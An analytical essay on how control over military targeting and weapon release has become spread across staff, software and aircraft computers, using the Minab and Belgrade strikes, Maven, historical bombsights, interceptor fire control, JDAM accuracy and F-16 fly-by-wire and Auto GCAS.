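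The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* summarises Bloomberg's account. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and the main American targeting database still listed it as a military site. By about 2017, satellite images showed walls between the school and the compound, and separate entrances. Images from 2018 showed a football field and brightly painted structures. In 2019, an American analyst noticed changes at the site but recorded them in a system separate from the main database. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that staff reviewed the building again in later years without updating the database.

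Vetting is meant to catch this kind of mistake by confirming that a target still does what the analysts think it does. There was little time for vetting because American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that the Pentagon had also cut the teams that map where civilians are and suggest less dangerous ways to attack, and that no member of those teams reviewed the site.

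Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that a fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, so the missiles had not strayed from a target in the neighbouring compound. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report. The finding about the point of impact suggests that the error was in the choice of target, and that better guidance would not have saved the children.

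The evidence on Minab is weaker than the evidence on Belgrade, because it comes from anonymous officials describing an unpublished report. But in both accounts, someone in the American government had information that should have raised doubts about the target, and it did not reach the people who approved the attack. No pilot could have noticed the school at Minab either, because the weapons were uncrewed Tomahawk cruise missiles.

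### Whether control by many people is still control

Critics of distributed control can point to both cases. If each person contributes a small part and trusts the others for the rest, nobody may know enough to stop a mistake. The officer who worked out the coordinates in the Belgrade case did not know where the embassy was, and the diplomats who did know had never heard of the target. Adding reviewers does not necessarily help. Suppose three reviewers each miss one wrong target in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one wrong target in a thousand gets past all three. But if they all miss targets for the same reason, such as an error in a database they all use, one in ten still gets through.

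It may also be hard to find anybody to answer for the mistake. In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia said that the aircrew who bombed the embassy should bear no responsibility for having been given the wrong target. It also said that it would be inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. Each conclusion is reasonable, but together they clear both the people who dropped the bombs and the people who ordered the attack. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. That is accountability of a kind, but discipline inside an agency is quite far from what people usually mean when they say that a human must answer for a decision to kill.

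Ekelhof accepts part of this criticism. She writes that responsibility for critical decisions is spread across the whole process, which provides several opportunities for checks, but that the complexity also makes the process prone to human error. She also notes that each person's decision limits what people later in the chain can decide. This makes her thesis less reassuring, because a bad decision in phase 2 can leave the people in phase 5 with nothing useful to decide.

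Defenders can reply that the staff catch many errors that no pilot could. A pilot cannot work out which part of a refinery would burn out of control, know that a special forces team will be in the next street at midnight, or recognise an unmarked building as a clinic. Pilots choosing their own targets from the air would make different mistakes, and probably more of them. When a commander suspends a doubtful target, nobody outside hears about it, so the public record consists mostly of failures and cannot show how often the checks succeed. Tenet also said that the embassy strike was the only one of the campaign that the CIA had organised, which suggests that a target from an inexperienced source was more likely to be wrong. But the later reviews exist to catch bad proposals, so they should have been able to deal with that.

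This is a good argument against giving the choice of planned targets back to aircrew, but it does not show that the organisation has control in every case. The layers of review are useful to the extent that they draw on different information and that somebody with doubts can stop the attack. In Belgrade the reviewers relied on the same databases, and the one person with doubts could raise them by telephone but could not stop the attack.

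Danielsson and Ljungkvist studied what targeting staff did during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which they chose because it looked like a highly standardised operation that would leave little room for individuals. They object to the view that human agency has been lost to procedure and technology. They also distrust the tidy cycle in military doctrine, which they regard as the armed forces' idealised picture of themselves. In practice, phases run in parallel and staff skip some steps. Danielsson and Ljungkvist treat targeting as a practice that people sustain through their actions. They sorted those actions by whether they kept the process running as intended or modified and challenged it, and found both kinds.

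They relied mainly on reports about lessons learned from the war, because civilians can seldom get classified targeting documents or watch staff at work, and they admit that such reports may simplify events. Their results also concern agency, which is broader than control. The officer who telephoned about the Belgrade target exercised agency by challenging the process, but the bombs fell anyway. Their approach is still useful for judging an organisation's control, because it draws attention to whether people can interrupt the process and what happens when they try.

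### Software that helps to choose targets

In 2018 Ekelhof warned that the debate on autonomous weapons was ignoring software that is not part of a weapon. Such software may select the images an analyst sees, or label a person in them as a combatant, and so influence which targets reach the approved list. If much of the control over an attack lies in target development, this software may affect that control more than a better guidance system would.

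Ekelhof's main example was Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to analyse video from drones. Staff could process only 10 to 15 percent of the video and spent 80 percent of their time on chores such as counting objects and typing the results into a spreadsheet. Shanahan, who led the project, expected software to move on to more demanding work, and Ekelhof names analysing whole target systems as a likely next step.

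Software of this kind now has a much larger role. The Maven Smart System, developed by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 sources of data and helps staff prepare targets. Officials told Bloomberg that before the war with Iran, it helped staff finish in minutes much of the target-list work that had taken hours in earlier conflicts. Some people at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, also expected it to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence, but it did not do so for the school in Minab. There is no evidence that it malfunctioned or chose the school independently. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it.

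The staff apparently believed the software performed a check that its maker did not consider part of the software's job. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition is meant to rule out this kind of misunderstanding between makers and users. A human still approved the targets, but that approval was a weaker safeguard if the people involved thought a machine had already compared the intelligence.

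Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, distinguishes three uses of such software: organising and presenting data, predicting what may happen, and recommending what to do. She argues that placing a human at the end of the process may create only the appearance of meaningful control, because earlier steps have already shaped what that person sees. People under pressure also tend to defer to a machine's output, which psychologists call automation bias. Bode uses the term "distributed agency" to mean that people and software shape a decision jointly, so their contributions cannot be neatly separated. Ekelhof's distributed control, by contrast, mainly concerns people at different desks.

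*Techno-legal tinkering in war* (Klonowska, 2026), which draws on interviews with American and Dutch military practitioners, found that armed forces were integrating AI slowly and with difficulty, and that it often added uncertainty to decisions. Users were frustrated by confidence scores, which indicate how likely an output is to be correct, and found them hard to interpret. Some forces experimented with setting a threshold in advance so that users would reject the system less often. Klonowska warns that a confidence score is not the same as the doubt a commander is legally required to consider. A program might assign 95 percent confidence to its identification of a military compound in an image, but if the image is seven years old, the score does not indicate who is there now.

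She also finds that developers gain some authority over targeting because they select the data, design the models, and sometimes adjust the software near the front. This would add them to the people who influence the target list, though most of them never attend the commander's board.

Software could also strengthen the staff's control. After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the functions told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. They could compare far more records than a human reviewer, but they could have found the analyst's 2019 note only if somebody had connected them to the system that held it.

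Klonowska argues that commanders should have to question whether relying on a system is reasonable in a specific situation. That would be hard at the pace of the first day of the war with Iran, when there were a thousand targets in 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half. Many people share the work and begin it earlier, but the commander can't look closely at more than a few of the targets.

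## How aiming and weapon release passed to computers

While planning staffs were taking over the choice of target, engineers were transferring aiming to machines because people in fast, high-flying aircraft could not judge accurately enough when to release a weapon.

### Why the moment of release matters

Take a bomber flying level at a height *h* of 6,000 metres and a speed of 250 metres per second, and ignore air resistance. The bomb keeps the aircraft's forward speed while gravity (*g*, 9.81 metres per second squared) pulls it down. It falls for

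t = √(2h/g) = √(12,000/9.81) ≈ 35 seconds

and in that time travels 250 × 35 metres forward, or about 8.7 kilometres. The crew therefore has to release it while the target is still 8.7 kilometres ahead. If they release it 0.2 seconds late, which is roughly how long a person takes to react to a light, it lands 50 metres too far on.

Small measurement errors make a bomb miss by more than slow reactions do. If the crew overestimate their height above the target by 100 metres, they expect the bomb to fall for 0.3 seconds longer than it will, so they release it early and it lands about 70 metres short. A one percent error in ground speed moves the impact point by almost 90 metres, and flying one degree off track moves it about 150 metres to the side. Air resistance also makes the bomb fall behind the aircraft, by a distance that depends on the bomb's shape.

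Nobody can do the full aiming calculation in their head during an attack, but a machine can. The calculation uses height, speed, wind and position, and does not depend on what the target is or who is inside it, so in principle a crew could hand over the whole calculation and still decide whether to attack.

### The Norden bombsight

The Norden bombsight, which American heavy bombers carried in the Second World War, was a mechanical computer attached to a telescope. The bombardier set the altitude, the airspeed and figures for the type of bomb, then looked through the telescope and turned knobs until the crosshairs stayed on the target. The rate at which the telescope had to tilt to keep the target centred gave the speed over the ground, and the sideways correction gave the drift caused by wind. The sight used these to calculate the release angle and dropped the bombs automatically when the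 telescope reached it. The sight was also linked to the autopilot, so the bombardier's adjustments steered the aircraft on the final run.

As early as the 1940s, neither the pilot nor the bombardier chose the instant of release. But the bombardier had to look at the target to aim, and could abandon the run if the target was wrong.

American bombers over Germany flew in tight formations for protection against fighters, and from 1943 the crews behind the lead bomber usually dropped their bombs when they saw its bombs fall, instead of aiming for themselves. Some of these aircraft carried no trained bombardier, only a crewman called a togglier who worked the switch. Like the pilot of Ekelhof's F-16, the togglier acted on a cue, but his came from another crew's bombs instead of a computer. A crewman's control over release could evidently be nominal even without any electronics in his aircraft.

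### The F-86D and the lead-collision course

After the war, the US Air Force needed to shoot down bombers that might arrive at night or in cloud. Jet fighters could close on jet bombers at over 1,000 miles per hour, and the Air National Guard notes that at such speeds they could not reliably hit the bombers with machine guns, even with radar and early computers.

Guns also put the pilot in a dangerous position, according to *The Rocket-Bearing Interceptors*, part of a formerly secret history by the Air Force's Air Defense Command. To keep hitting a bomber, the pilot had to point the fighter slightly ahead of it and turn with it, following a curve that ended behind the bomber's tail and within range of its guns. A salvo of rockets had to be on target for only an instant, so a pilot with rockets could attack in a straight line from any direction.

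That straight line was called a lead-collision course, and it was very nearly a collision course. The interceptor flew towards the place where the bomber was going to be, and the rockets got there first. In the time they took to reach the bomber, they travelled about 500 yards further than the interceptor did. The computer had to find a heading and a time *T* for which

distance to the meeting point = V × T + 500 yards

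where *V* is the interceptor's speed and the meeting point is where the bomber will be after *T* seconds.

Suppose the interceptor flies at 300 yards per second, the bomber crosses its path at right angles at 200 yards per second, and *T* is 20 seconds. The interceptor then starts 6,500 yards from the meeting point and the bomber 4,000 yards. Twenty seconds later, the rockets and the bomber reach that point together, while the interceptor is still 500 yards short of it. The interceptor gets there less than two seconds later. If the rockets missed, the bomber is by then more than 300 yards past the point.

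In a head-on attack the same two aircraft approach each other at 500 yards per second, just over 1,000 miles per hour, so they close the 500 yards in about one second. There is almost no sideways clearance either. Hughes Aircraft, which made the fire control system, explained that the vertical gap depended on the angle between the two courses, the pilot's steering errors and how far the rockets dropped in flight. The computer normally allowed about 20 yards for that drop. An aiming error could therefore make the rockets miss the bomber or kill the interceptor's pilot in a collision.

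The F-86D, which reached American squadrons in 1953, had a single pilot and carried 24 unguided rockets. The pilot searched with the radar, picked an echo and locked the radar onto it, typically at ten to fifteen miles for a large bomber. The pilot then steered to keep a dot on the screen centred in a circle. From 20 seconds before impact, the circles on the screen shrank to show the time remaining. About four seconds before firing, a prompt appeared for the pilot to arm the rockets, according to Paulos in *A Pioneering Aircraft*. The computer then fired 6, 12 or all 24 at the moment it had calculated, and an X on the screen showed that they had gone.

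The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force writes that electronics replaced the second crew member whom other interceptors of the time carried. But an Air Force test in early 1954 found that an average person, though able to do both crew members' jobs after enough training, for the time being needed very close direction from controllers on the ground and had very limited success in some kinds of attack. The controllers had apparently taken over some of the second crew member's work.

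The pilot still chose which radar echo to attack, steered, armed the rockets and could break off, but no longer chose the moment of firing. This took away little control over the decision to attack, because nobody could have used that last second to reconsider. The larger problem was that the pilot might know the target only as a radar echo.

The Air Force guarded against that risk in training. At its weapons centre in Yuma, Arizona, crews fired at banners that a bomber towed on a cable at least 5,000 feet long. *The Rocketry Program*, another part of the same command history, describes how a second aircraft followed each single-seat interceptor. Twenty seconds before impact, the second aircraft's pilot checked everyone's position to make sure that the interceptor's radar had not locked onto the bomber, then cleared the attack or called it off. The fire control system would have solved the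 equation for the bomber just as well as for the banner. In a real attack in cloud, there would have been no second pilot with a clear view.

### When the fire control system failed

Pilots of the earlier gun-armed interceptors could ignore the fire control system and shoot by eye. The commander of the Yuma centre said that the earlier systems left a pilot several alternatives if part of the equipment failed, and that the new ones did not. An F-86D pilot with a broken computer had few useful ways to attack.

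The equipment was often broken. From mid-1953 to mid-1954, on average no more than half of the F-86Ds were fit to fly. At the end of December 1953 the Air Force grounded all of them to modify the fuel system, and it did not release the last until March. A wing at Otis Air Force Base in Massachusetts reported that the fire control system was hard to adjust, did not work for long once adjusted, and had arrived without maintenance instructions. By autumn 1954 the command had just over 90 of the most highly skilled fire control technicians, although it was supposed to have nearly 500.

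One general suggested leaving a few proven older aircraft in each squadron. Major General Frederic Smith, the command's vice commander, refused because squadrons would rely on the older aircraft and take longer to master the new one. The command later left some older aircraft with squadrons to stand alert. Smith's reasoning is uncomfortable but not foolish, since people learn a difficult machine faster when they have no alternative. His approach weakened the air defence of the United States for a time, a risk the command knowingly accepted.

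The commander at Yuma, Colonel Robert Worley, also concluded that one could no longer judge a squadron's readiness by its aircrew alone. An attack succeeded only if the ground controller, the pilot and the maintenance staff were all good at their jobs. Ekelhof's idea of distributed control mainly concerns who chooses the target, but by 1953 control over the effect of an interceptor's weapons was distributed as well. A technician's mistakes in setting up the radar could cause a wider miss than the pilot's steering errors.

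### The F-102 and F-106, and steering from the ground

The next two interceptors added automatic steering. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Convair F-102A Delta Dagger* describes radar guiding the F-102 into position and electronics firing its rockets and missiles at the proper moment. For the first few years, the aircraft largely fell short of this description. According to McMullen's *History of Air Defense Weapons*, the Air Force was in such a hurry that it began accepting F-102As in January 1956, before anyone had tested the full fire control system in the air. The 384 systems Hughes had delivered by the end of that year lacked the automatic attack function and the data link, a radio channel that sends instructions to an aircraft as data instead of speech. Each of the first 353 aircraft later needed about four months of work to bring it up to standard.

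The data link connected interceptors to SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, an American air defence network. Its large digital computers collected reports from many radars and, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Thin Aluminum Line*, directed interceptors towards their targets. Controllers had previously given headings by voice. The link let SAGE send a heading, height and speed directly to the aircraft, and the autopilot could follow some of these commands.

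The F-106, which entered service in 1959, took this automation furthest. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Convair F-106A Delta Dart*, its MA-1 system could take control after take-off, fly to the right height and attack position, fire the missiles, break off and bring the aircraft back near its base, where the pilot took over for the landing. The weapons the system could fire included the Genie, a nuclear rocket. But according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, SAGE flew the aircraft until just before touchdown.

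Mark Foxwell, an Air Force colonel who flew the F-106 and was the last commander of the service's Interceptor Weapons School, recalled that the throttle was always manual and that pilots could choose whether to couple the autopilot to the data link. He said he never coupled them.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the museum describes what the system could do if the pilot handed over control, while Foxwell describes what one pilot chose to do. Other pilots did let the autopilot follow headings and heights sent from the ground. But the museum's account appears to leave out the pilot's role in controlling the throttle. *Flight Controls, MA-1, SAGE*, a page on a website for F-106 veterans, repeats the general claim that computers could fly most of the mission, but its detailed description of the data link has the pilot setting the throttle by hand to reach the speed SAGE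 requested. The detailed description is more likely to be right, because it follows each signal from the ground transmitter to the cockpit instruments.

The same page describes two forms of control. In "close control", SAGE calculated the interception and sent finished commands. In "modified close control", it sent the target's position and movement, and the aircraft's own computer calculated the approach. In both cases the pilot had to lock the radar onto the target, after which the MA-1 conducted the attack and the firing sequence without using the data link. So even on the most automated interceptor of its day, a person confirmed which echo to attack, though it had usually already been picked out on the ground.

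The data link was unreliable too. In January 1959, only 32 percent of data link sorties succeeded in the first air division to use SAGE in operations, and crews often went back to voice. By April, 68 percent succeeded. Earlier interceptors with an early type of data link flew these sorties, as the first F-106s did not arrive until May.

McMullen writes that the F-106 pilot's main job in flight was to monitor the MA-1. The main instrument for this was the Tactical Situation Display, a moving map with symbols for the interceptor and its target, but it was so unreliable that the Air Force disconnected it. By February 1960 Air Defense Command had a list of 63 changes it wanted in the MA-1. The F-106 was an all-weather interceptor, but in March the command forbade pilots to fly it on instruments unless the clouds were above 5,000 feet and visibility was at least five miles, because its communication,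 navigation and landing equipment could not be trusted. Planners estimated that bringing the aircraft up to standard would take 800,000 hours of labour.

These histories run only to 1962, and the command wrote them while it was still arguing for money to fix the aircraft, so it probably gave extra attention to the faults of new equipment. They are still good evidence that what crews did could differ from what a system's design called for. An F-106 pilot in early 1960 had more to do than the designers intended because parts of the system did not work.

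### Two ways of releasing a bomb

In modern attack aircraft, a computer helps aim almost every bomb, but the pilot can choose between modes that divide the work differently.

The first mode shows the *continuously computed impact point*. A mark on the head-up display, a transparent screen in front of the pilot, shows where the bomb would land if released at that moment. The computer adjusts the mark for dive angle, speed, height and wind. A U.S. Navy training manual instructs the pilot to place an aiming line over the target and press the release button when the mark moves up to the target. The manual warns that the mode is "not magical", because the mark's accuracy depends on the data entered and how smoothly the pilot flies. If the wind over the target differs from the forecast, the pilot may have to aim away from the target to compensate.

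Before such computers, pilots aimed with a fixed mark and had to reach the planned height, speed and dive angle at the same moment. The U.S. Navy's *Glossary* still lists a non-computing sight of this kind. The computed mark removes most of that difficulty, but the pilot still has to keep watching the target and decide when to release the weapon.

The second mode uses a *continuously computed release point*. The computer first needs the target's position, which may come from coordinates entered before take-off. In an F-16, the pilot can refine this position by moving a cursor over the target's radar echo. The display then shows which way to steer and how close the release point is. The pilot holds down the weapon release switch, and the computer drops the bomb when the aircraft reaches that point.

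In this mode, the pilot presses the switch to give release consent and the computer times the drop, which can come noticeably later. One F-16 mode, for throwing a bomb forward out of a climb, lets the pilot set a minimum height for release. If the aircraft reaches the release point below that height, the computer can delay the drop by up to five seconds, and the bomb lands beyond the target.

The mode also affects whether a pilot can notice a mistake. If an F-16's computer overestimates the aircraft's height above the target, it calculates too long a fall and releases the bomb early, as in the example of the 100-metre error. In clear weather the pilot can see that the box marking the target on the head-up display sits short of the actual target, but cloud hides the target and leaves the pilot nothing to compare the box with.

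Only the first mode requires the pilot to see the target to aim the bomb. In the second mode, the pilot can still look at the target in good weather and can let go of the switch at any time before the bomb drops.

### The JDAM's release envelope

An unguided bomb has to leave the aircraft at one point in the sky to hit the target. A guided bomb can correct its path, so it can reach the target from anywhere within a region. *Launch Acceptability Region (LAR)* explains that for any weapon this region depends on the aircraft's height, speed and heading, and sometimes on how far away the weapon's sensor can make out the target. The JDAM has no such sensor because it homes on coordinates.

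The JDAM is a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one. Its tail contains an inertial navigation system, which works out the bomb's position from its accelerations and turns, and a satellite receiver, which corrects the small errors as they build up. According to *Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM) Operations*, the bomb tests itself and aligns its navigation system with the aircraft's while still under the wing. The crew can load the target data and the release envelope before take-off. *Boeing (McDonnell Douglas) JDAM* gives a typical range of 8 to 24 kilometres from normal operating heights. It adds that the pilot is informed throughout the mission whether the aircraft is inside the envelope for the chosen coordinates.

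This makes timing much less important. At 250 metres per second, an aircraft takes 16 seconds to cross an envelope four kilometres deep. Releasing a guided bomb two seconds late within that envelope does not reduce its accuracy, whereas an unguided bomb released two seconds late would land 500 metres beyond the target. The pilot has, in a sense, regained some freedom to choose when to release, which is why Ekelhof could describe the F-16's computer as suggesting the most effective time.

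But the pilot has little use for that freedom. With the Norden sight and the computed mark, the person aiming had to look at the target, which gave a last chance to check that it was the right one. Aiming by coordinates doesn't require anyone to look, so this check can disappear, as it did in Ekelhof's example.

### Bombing accuracy since 1941

In 1941 British bomber crews navigated and aimed largely by eye and decided for themselves when to release their bombs. They reported encouraging results after each raid, which the civil servant D. M. Butt then compared with photographs taken on raids in June and July. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, he found that one in three of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target got within five miles of it, and only one in ten did over Germany's main industrial area. A summary of the report at EPFL, a Swiss university, adds that the proportion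 was two in five under a full moon and one in fifteen under a new moon. These figures exclude aircraft that never found anything to attack, so the true performance was worse.

These crews had nearly complete freedom over weapon release but hardly any control over its effect. Many believed they had hit targets that they had missed by miles. This suggests that aircrew did not lose control they had once had when computers took over the aiming.

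Early radio aids helped only somewhat. The British introduced Gee in 1942, but even with a good fix, a crew knew only that they were within a diamond-shaped area three to four miles long and half a mile wide, according to the Canadian government's official history. In April 1942, one Canadian pilot claimed only that his bombs had fallen on Germany.

American crews bombing by day with the Norden sight were more accurate, but far less so than the sight's reputation suggested. After the war, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that only about 20 percent of the bombs aimed at precision targets had fallen within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. The monthly figure reached 70 percent in February 1945. The sight changed little in that time, so the improvement must have come largely from other factors, such as experience and weaker German defences.

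For guided bombs, engineers usually state the circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aiming point within which half the bombs fall. An encyclopedia article, *Joint Direct Attack Munition*, gives the JDAM a CEP of 5 metres or less with satellite signals, and 30 metres or less without them for flights of up to 100 seconds. If misses scatter in a bell-shaped pattern around the aiming point, the chance that one bomb lands within a distance *r* is

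P = 1 − 0.5^((r/CEP)²)

By this calculation, a JDAM with satellite signals has about a 94 percent chance of hitting a small building with a radius of 10 metres. If an enemy jams the signals, the chance falls to about 7 percent. American bombers in the war dropped an average of 20 percent of their bombs within 1,000 feet of the aim point, which corresponds to a CEP of roughly 540 metres and about a 1 in 4,000 chance of hitting the same building with one bomb.

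| Bomb | CEP | Chance of landing within 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| American, Second World War average | about 540 m | about 1 in 4,000 |
| JDAM without satellite signals | 30 m | about 7 percent |
| JDAM with satellite signals | 5 m | about 94 percent |

The comparison is rough because the wartime figure comes from combat, while the JDAM figures are stated performance. Wartime misses also included whole formations that bombed the wrong place, which a bell curve doesn't describe. But the gap is too large for any plausible correction to close. Control over the weapon's effect increased enormously while the aimer did less.

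More accurate bombing did not always require giving computers more control. The computed impact point improved accuracy but left the release to the pilot. Laser-guided bombs, which American aircraft used from the late 1960s, were accurate long before the JDAM and still required someone to keep a laser on the target until impact.

All these distances are measured from the aiming point, so they leave out mistakes like the one in Belgrade. A single wrong digit that shifts the latitude by one minute moves the impact by 1.85 kilometres, far more than pressing a switch late could. The US Marine Corps allows for such errors on its training ranges. In MCAS Yuma's *JDAM Launch Acceptable Regions for R2507* (2015), planners drew the danger zones so that no more than one bomb or fragment in a million would escape them. They assumed at least three independent checks of the target data before each release.

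## How computers came to share control of the aircraft itself

An F-106 pilot could leave the autopilot disconnected from the ground network and fly the interceptor by hand, but an F-16 pilot cannot bypass the flight computer because no rods or cables connect the stick to the surfaces that steer the aircraft. The stick sends electrical signals to the computer, which combines them with measurements of the aircraft's motion before moving the surfaces. Engineers call this *fly-by-wire*.

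### An airframe that depends on its computer

Anderson explains in *Development of an Active Fly-by-Wire Flight Control System* why General Dynamics, which designed the F-16, moved the centre of gravity further back than in most earlier aircraft. Those aircraft were stable in pitch, the up-and-down movement of the nose. If a gust raised the nose, the airflow over the tail pushed it back down, much as feathers keep an arrow straight. This stability came from placing the weight well forward, but below the speed of sound the tail then had to push down to hold the nose up, which reduced total lift and added drag. With the centre of gravity further back, the tail added lift at those speeds, so the aircraft could turn harder and fly further.

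The drawback of an unstable aircraft was that the airflow no longer corrected disturbances, so small ones grew. If a one-degree disturbance doubled every half second, it would reach 16 degrees in two seconds, and the pilot would have to correct each new disturbance early, for the whole flight. Anderson concludes that nobody can control an unstable aircraft without a computer that works all the time. There was therefore also no reason to keep a mechanical linkage as a backup, since a pilot could not have flown the aircraft with it.

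The F-16 was only mildly unstable. Anderson reports that the prototype, the YF-16, was unstable on all of its first 31 flights in 1974. In *Simulator Study of the Effectiveness of an Automatic Control System*, Gilbert, Nguyen and Van Gunst (1976) modelled the same design for NASA with the weight very slightly further forward and found it roughly neutral, meaning it would neither correct nor amplify a disturbance.

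Because the pilot could not fly the aircraft without the computer, General Dynamics built it with four separate electronic channels. The system compares three of them and uses the middle value. If one channel drifts too far from the other two, the fourth replaces it. If another then fails, the system uses the smaller of the two remaining signals. Batteries can keep the computer running for about ten minutes if both generators fail.

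### From a pull on the stick to a movement of the tail

The prototype's stick hardly moved. It measured how hard the pilot pushed or pulled, and the computer treated a pull as a request for a certain acceleration, in multiples of gravity (*g*). In level flight, an aircraft and its pilot experience 1 g. In a 4 g turn, the pilot feels four times as heavy. A simplified version of the control law that Gilbert and colleagues describe is:

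error = g requested − g measured

nose-up tail command = A × error + B × accumulated error − C × angle of attack − D × pitch rate

The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and the pitch rate is how fast the nose is rising. Engineers choose the constants A to D.

Suppose the pilot pulls hard enough to request 4 g while the aircraft is at 1 g. The error is 3 g, so the tail moves to raise the nose. As the acceleration builds, the error shrinks, and at 4 g the accumulated term holds the tail in the position needed to stay there. If a gust then pushes the aircraft to 4.5 g, the error becomes −0.5 g and the computer lowers the nose, although the pilot's pull has not changed. The angle-of-attack term supplies the stability that the airframe lacks, and the pitch-rate term damps the motion.

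The pilot therefore controls the result, and the computer determines how to achieve it. The same pull on the stick can produce quite different tail movements at different speeds, and the pilot does not need to know what they are.

### What the limiters prevent

A wing that meets the air at too steep an angle stalls, and the aircraft may spin. Too many g can break the airframe. Anderson writes that General Dynamics could have protected the pilot with a bigger tail and a stronger structure, but the extra weight and drag would have spoiled the aircraft's performance. The company instead relied partly on the computer, so that pilots could manoeuvre with "complete abandon".

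The limiters cap the request before it enters the control law. In the version that Gilbert and colleagues simulated, the maximum g a pilot can request falls by 0.32 g for each degree of angle of attack between 15 and 22.5 degrees, and by 1.01 g for each degree above that. By 27 degrees, the limiter has taken away

7.5 × 0.32 + 4.5 × 1.01 ≈ 6.9 g

and what remains is about 1 g, only enough to support the aircraft's weight. Above 30 degrees, the system pushes the nose down as hard as it can, whatever the pilot does with the stick. The sensor could not measure larger angles, so beyond that point the computer would have been working blind.

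When the researchers removed most of this protection, the simulated aircraft exceeded the limit almost immediately and appeared to enter a spin. With the full system working, it never went out of control in any of the simulated combat tasks. But the pilot often pulled harder than the maximum without realising it, and even tried to make fine adjustments in that range, which had no effect. He also found that the g limiter sometimes slowed him down when he tried to raise the nose towards a target.

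The limiters could fail too. Gilbert and colleagues found three kinds of low-speed manoeuvre, including a vertical climb into a stall, in which the air flowed too slowly over the tail for the computer to control the aircraft. NASA's *Simulator study of stall/post-stall characteristics of a fighter airplane* later showed that rapid, large rolls could also make the nose pitch out of control. Both results come from simulators using wind-tunnel data, so they are better evidence of the type of weakness than of the exact point at which a real F-16 would lose control.

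### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The limiters stop a pilot from exceeding the aircraft's limits, but an aircraft within those limits can still fly into a hill. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Some pilots black out under high g, and others lose their sense of which way is up. The US Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent these crashes. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that a computer already essentially controlled the F-16, so engineers could add the system largely as software.

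Skoog, in *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, sets out how it works. Skoog managed the project at NASA.

1. The navigation system places the aircraft on a stored digital map of terrain heights.
2. The software scans the part of the map that the aircraft could soon reach and reduces it to a profile showing the highest ground at each distance ahead.
3. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, using the aircraft's weight, configuration and available thrust.
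4. It compares that path with the profile. As long as the path clears the ground, the pilot keeps control.
5. When the path touches the profile, an autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g.
6. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, the autopilot returns control to the pilot.

In step 3, the system predicts the path of the escape maneuver rather than the aircraft's present course. A pilot diving at the ground is on a collision course throughout the dive, so a system that reacted to the present course alone would interrupt every diving attack.

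The height needed for an escape varies a great deal. For an upright aircraft at a constant speed *V*, diving at an angle *γ* and pulling 5 g at once, the height lost is

(V²/g) × ln((5 − cos γ)/4)

At 250 metres per second, an aircraft loses about 210 metres of height recovering from a 30-degree dive and 750 metres recovering from a 60-degree dive. If it is upside down and needs a second to roll upright first, it loses roughly another 125 metres in the shallower dive or 215 metres in the steeper one. A system that always took control at 750 metres above the ground would leave no margin in the steeper dive and would act more than four seconds too early in the shallower one.

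### Why the designers worried about nuisance activations

Skoog lists three design criteria for Auto GCAS in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot's mission, and prevent collisions. The system exists to prevent collisions, but it can't do so if pilots switch it off, and most soon would if it kept taking control during low flying. An automatic recovery at the wrong moment could also spoil an attack.

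Older systems only gave warnings. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains that these produced false alarms and were useless to an unconscious pilot. To find out how late an automatic recovery had to be for pilots to accept it, the developers had pilots fly towards terrain, pull up at their own comfort threshold, and rate their anxiety. The *nuisance budget* is the time between the moment a recovery stops being a nuisance and the last moment it can still succeed. Earlier developers had measured nuisance by height above the ground, but measuring it in seconds allowed one rule to cover both shallow and steep dives.

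Lyons and colleagues also interviewed 15 test pilots, whose trust in the system depended most on whether it avoided false alarms. Pilots also trusted it more because it flies a manoeuvre they already learn, and because two arrowheads on the head-up display move towards each other as a recovery approaches. But Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots might use the arrowheads to judge how much closer to the ground they can fly, or take more risks because they expect the system to save them.

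The pilot can end an Auto GCAS recovery at any time, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*. A disoriented pilot can also start one by hand. An unconscious pilot can do neither, so Auto GCAS acts entirely on its own in the cases where it is most useful. Few people object, probably because almost no pilot wants to hit the ground and a computer can establish where the ground is. Locating the ground is a different kind of problem from deciding whether a building is a lawful target.

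### Aircraft saved, and known limits

The latest published total comes from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. Tal Galaor, who heads its Israeli branch, said Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), a December report on Israel's plans to install the system. An undated count by the Air Force Research Laboratory, in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

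One of the saved pilots was a student who blacked out during a training flight in May 2016. In an Air Force interview quoted in AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, the pilot recalled starting a turn and then waking up to the word "recover". By then, the system had begun to right the aircraft.

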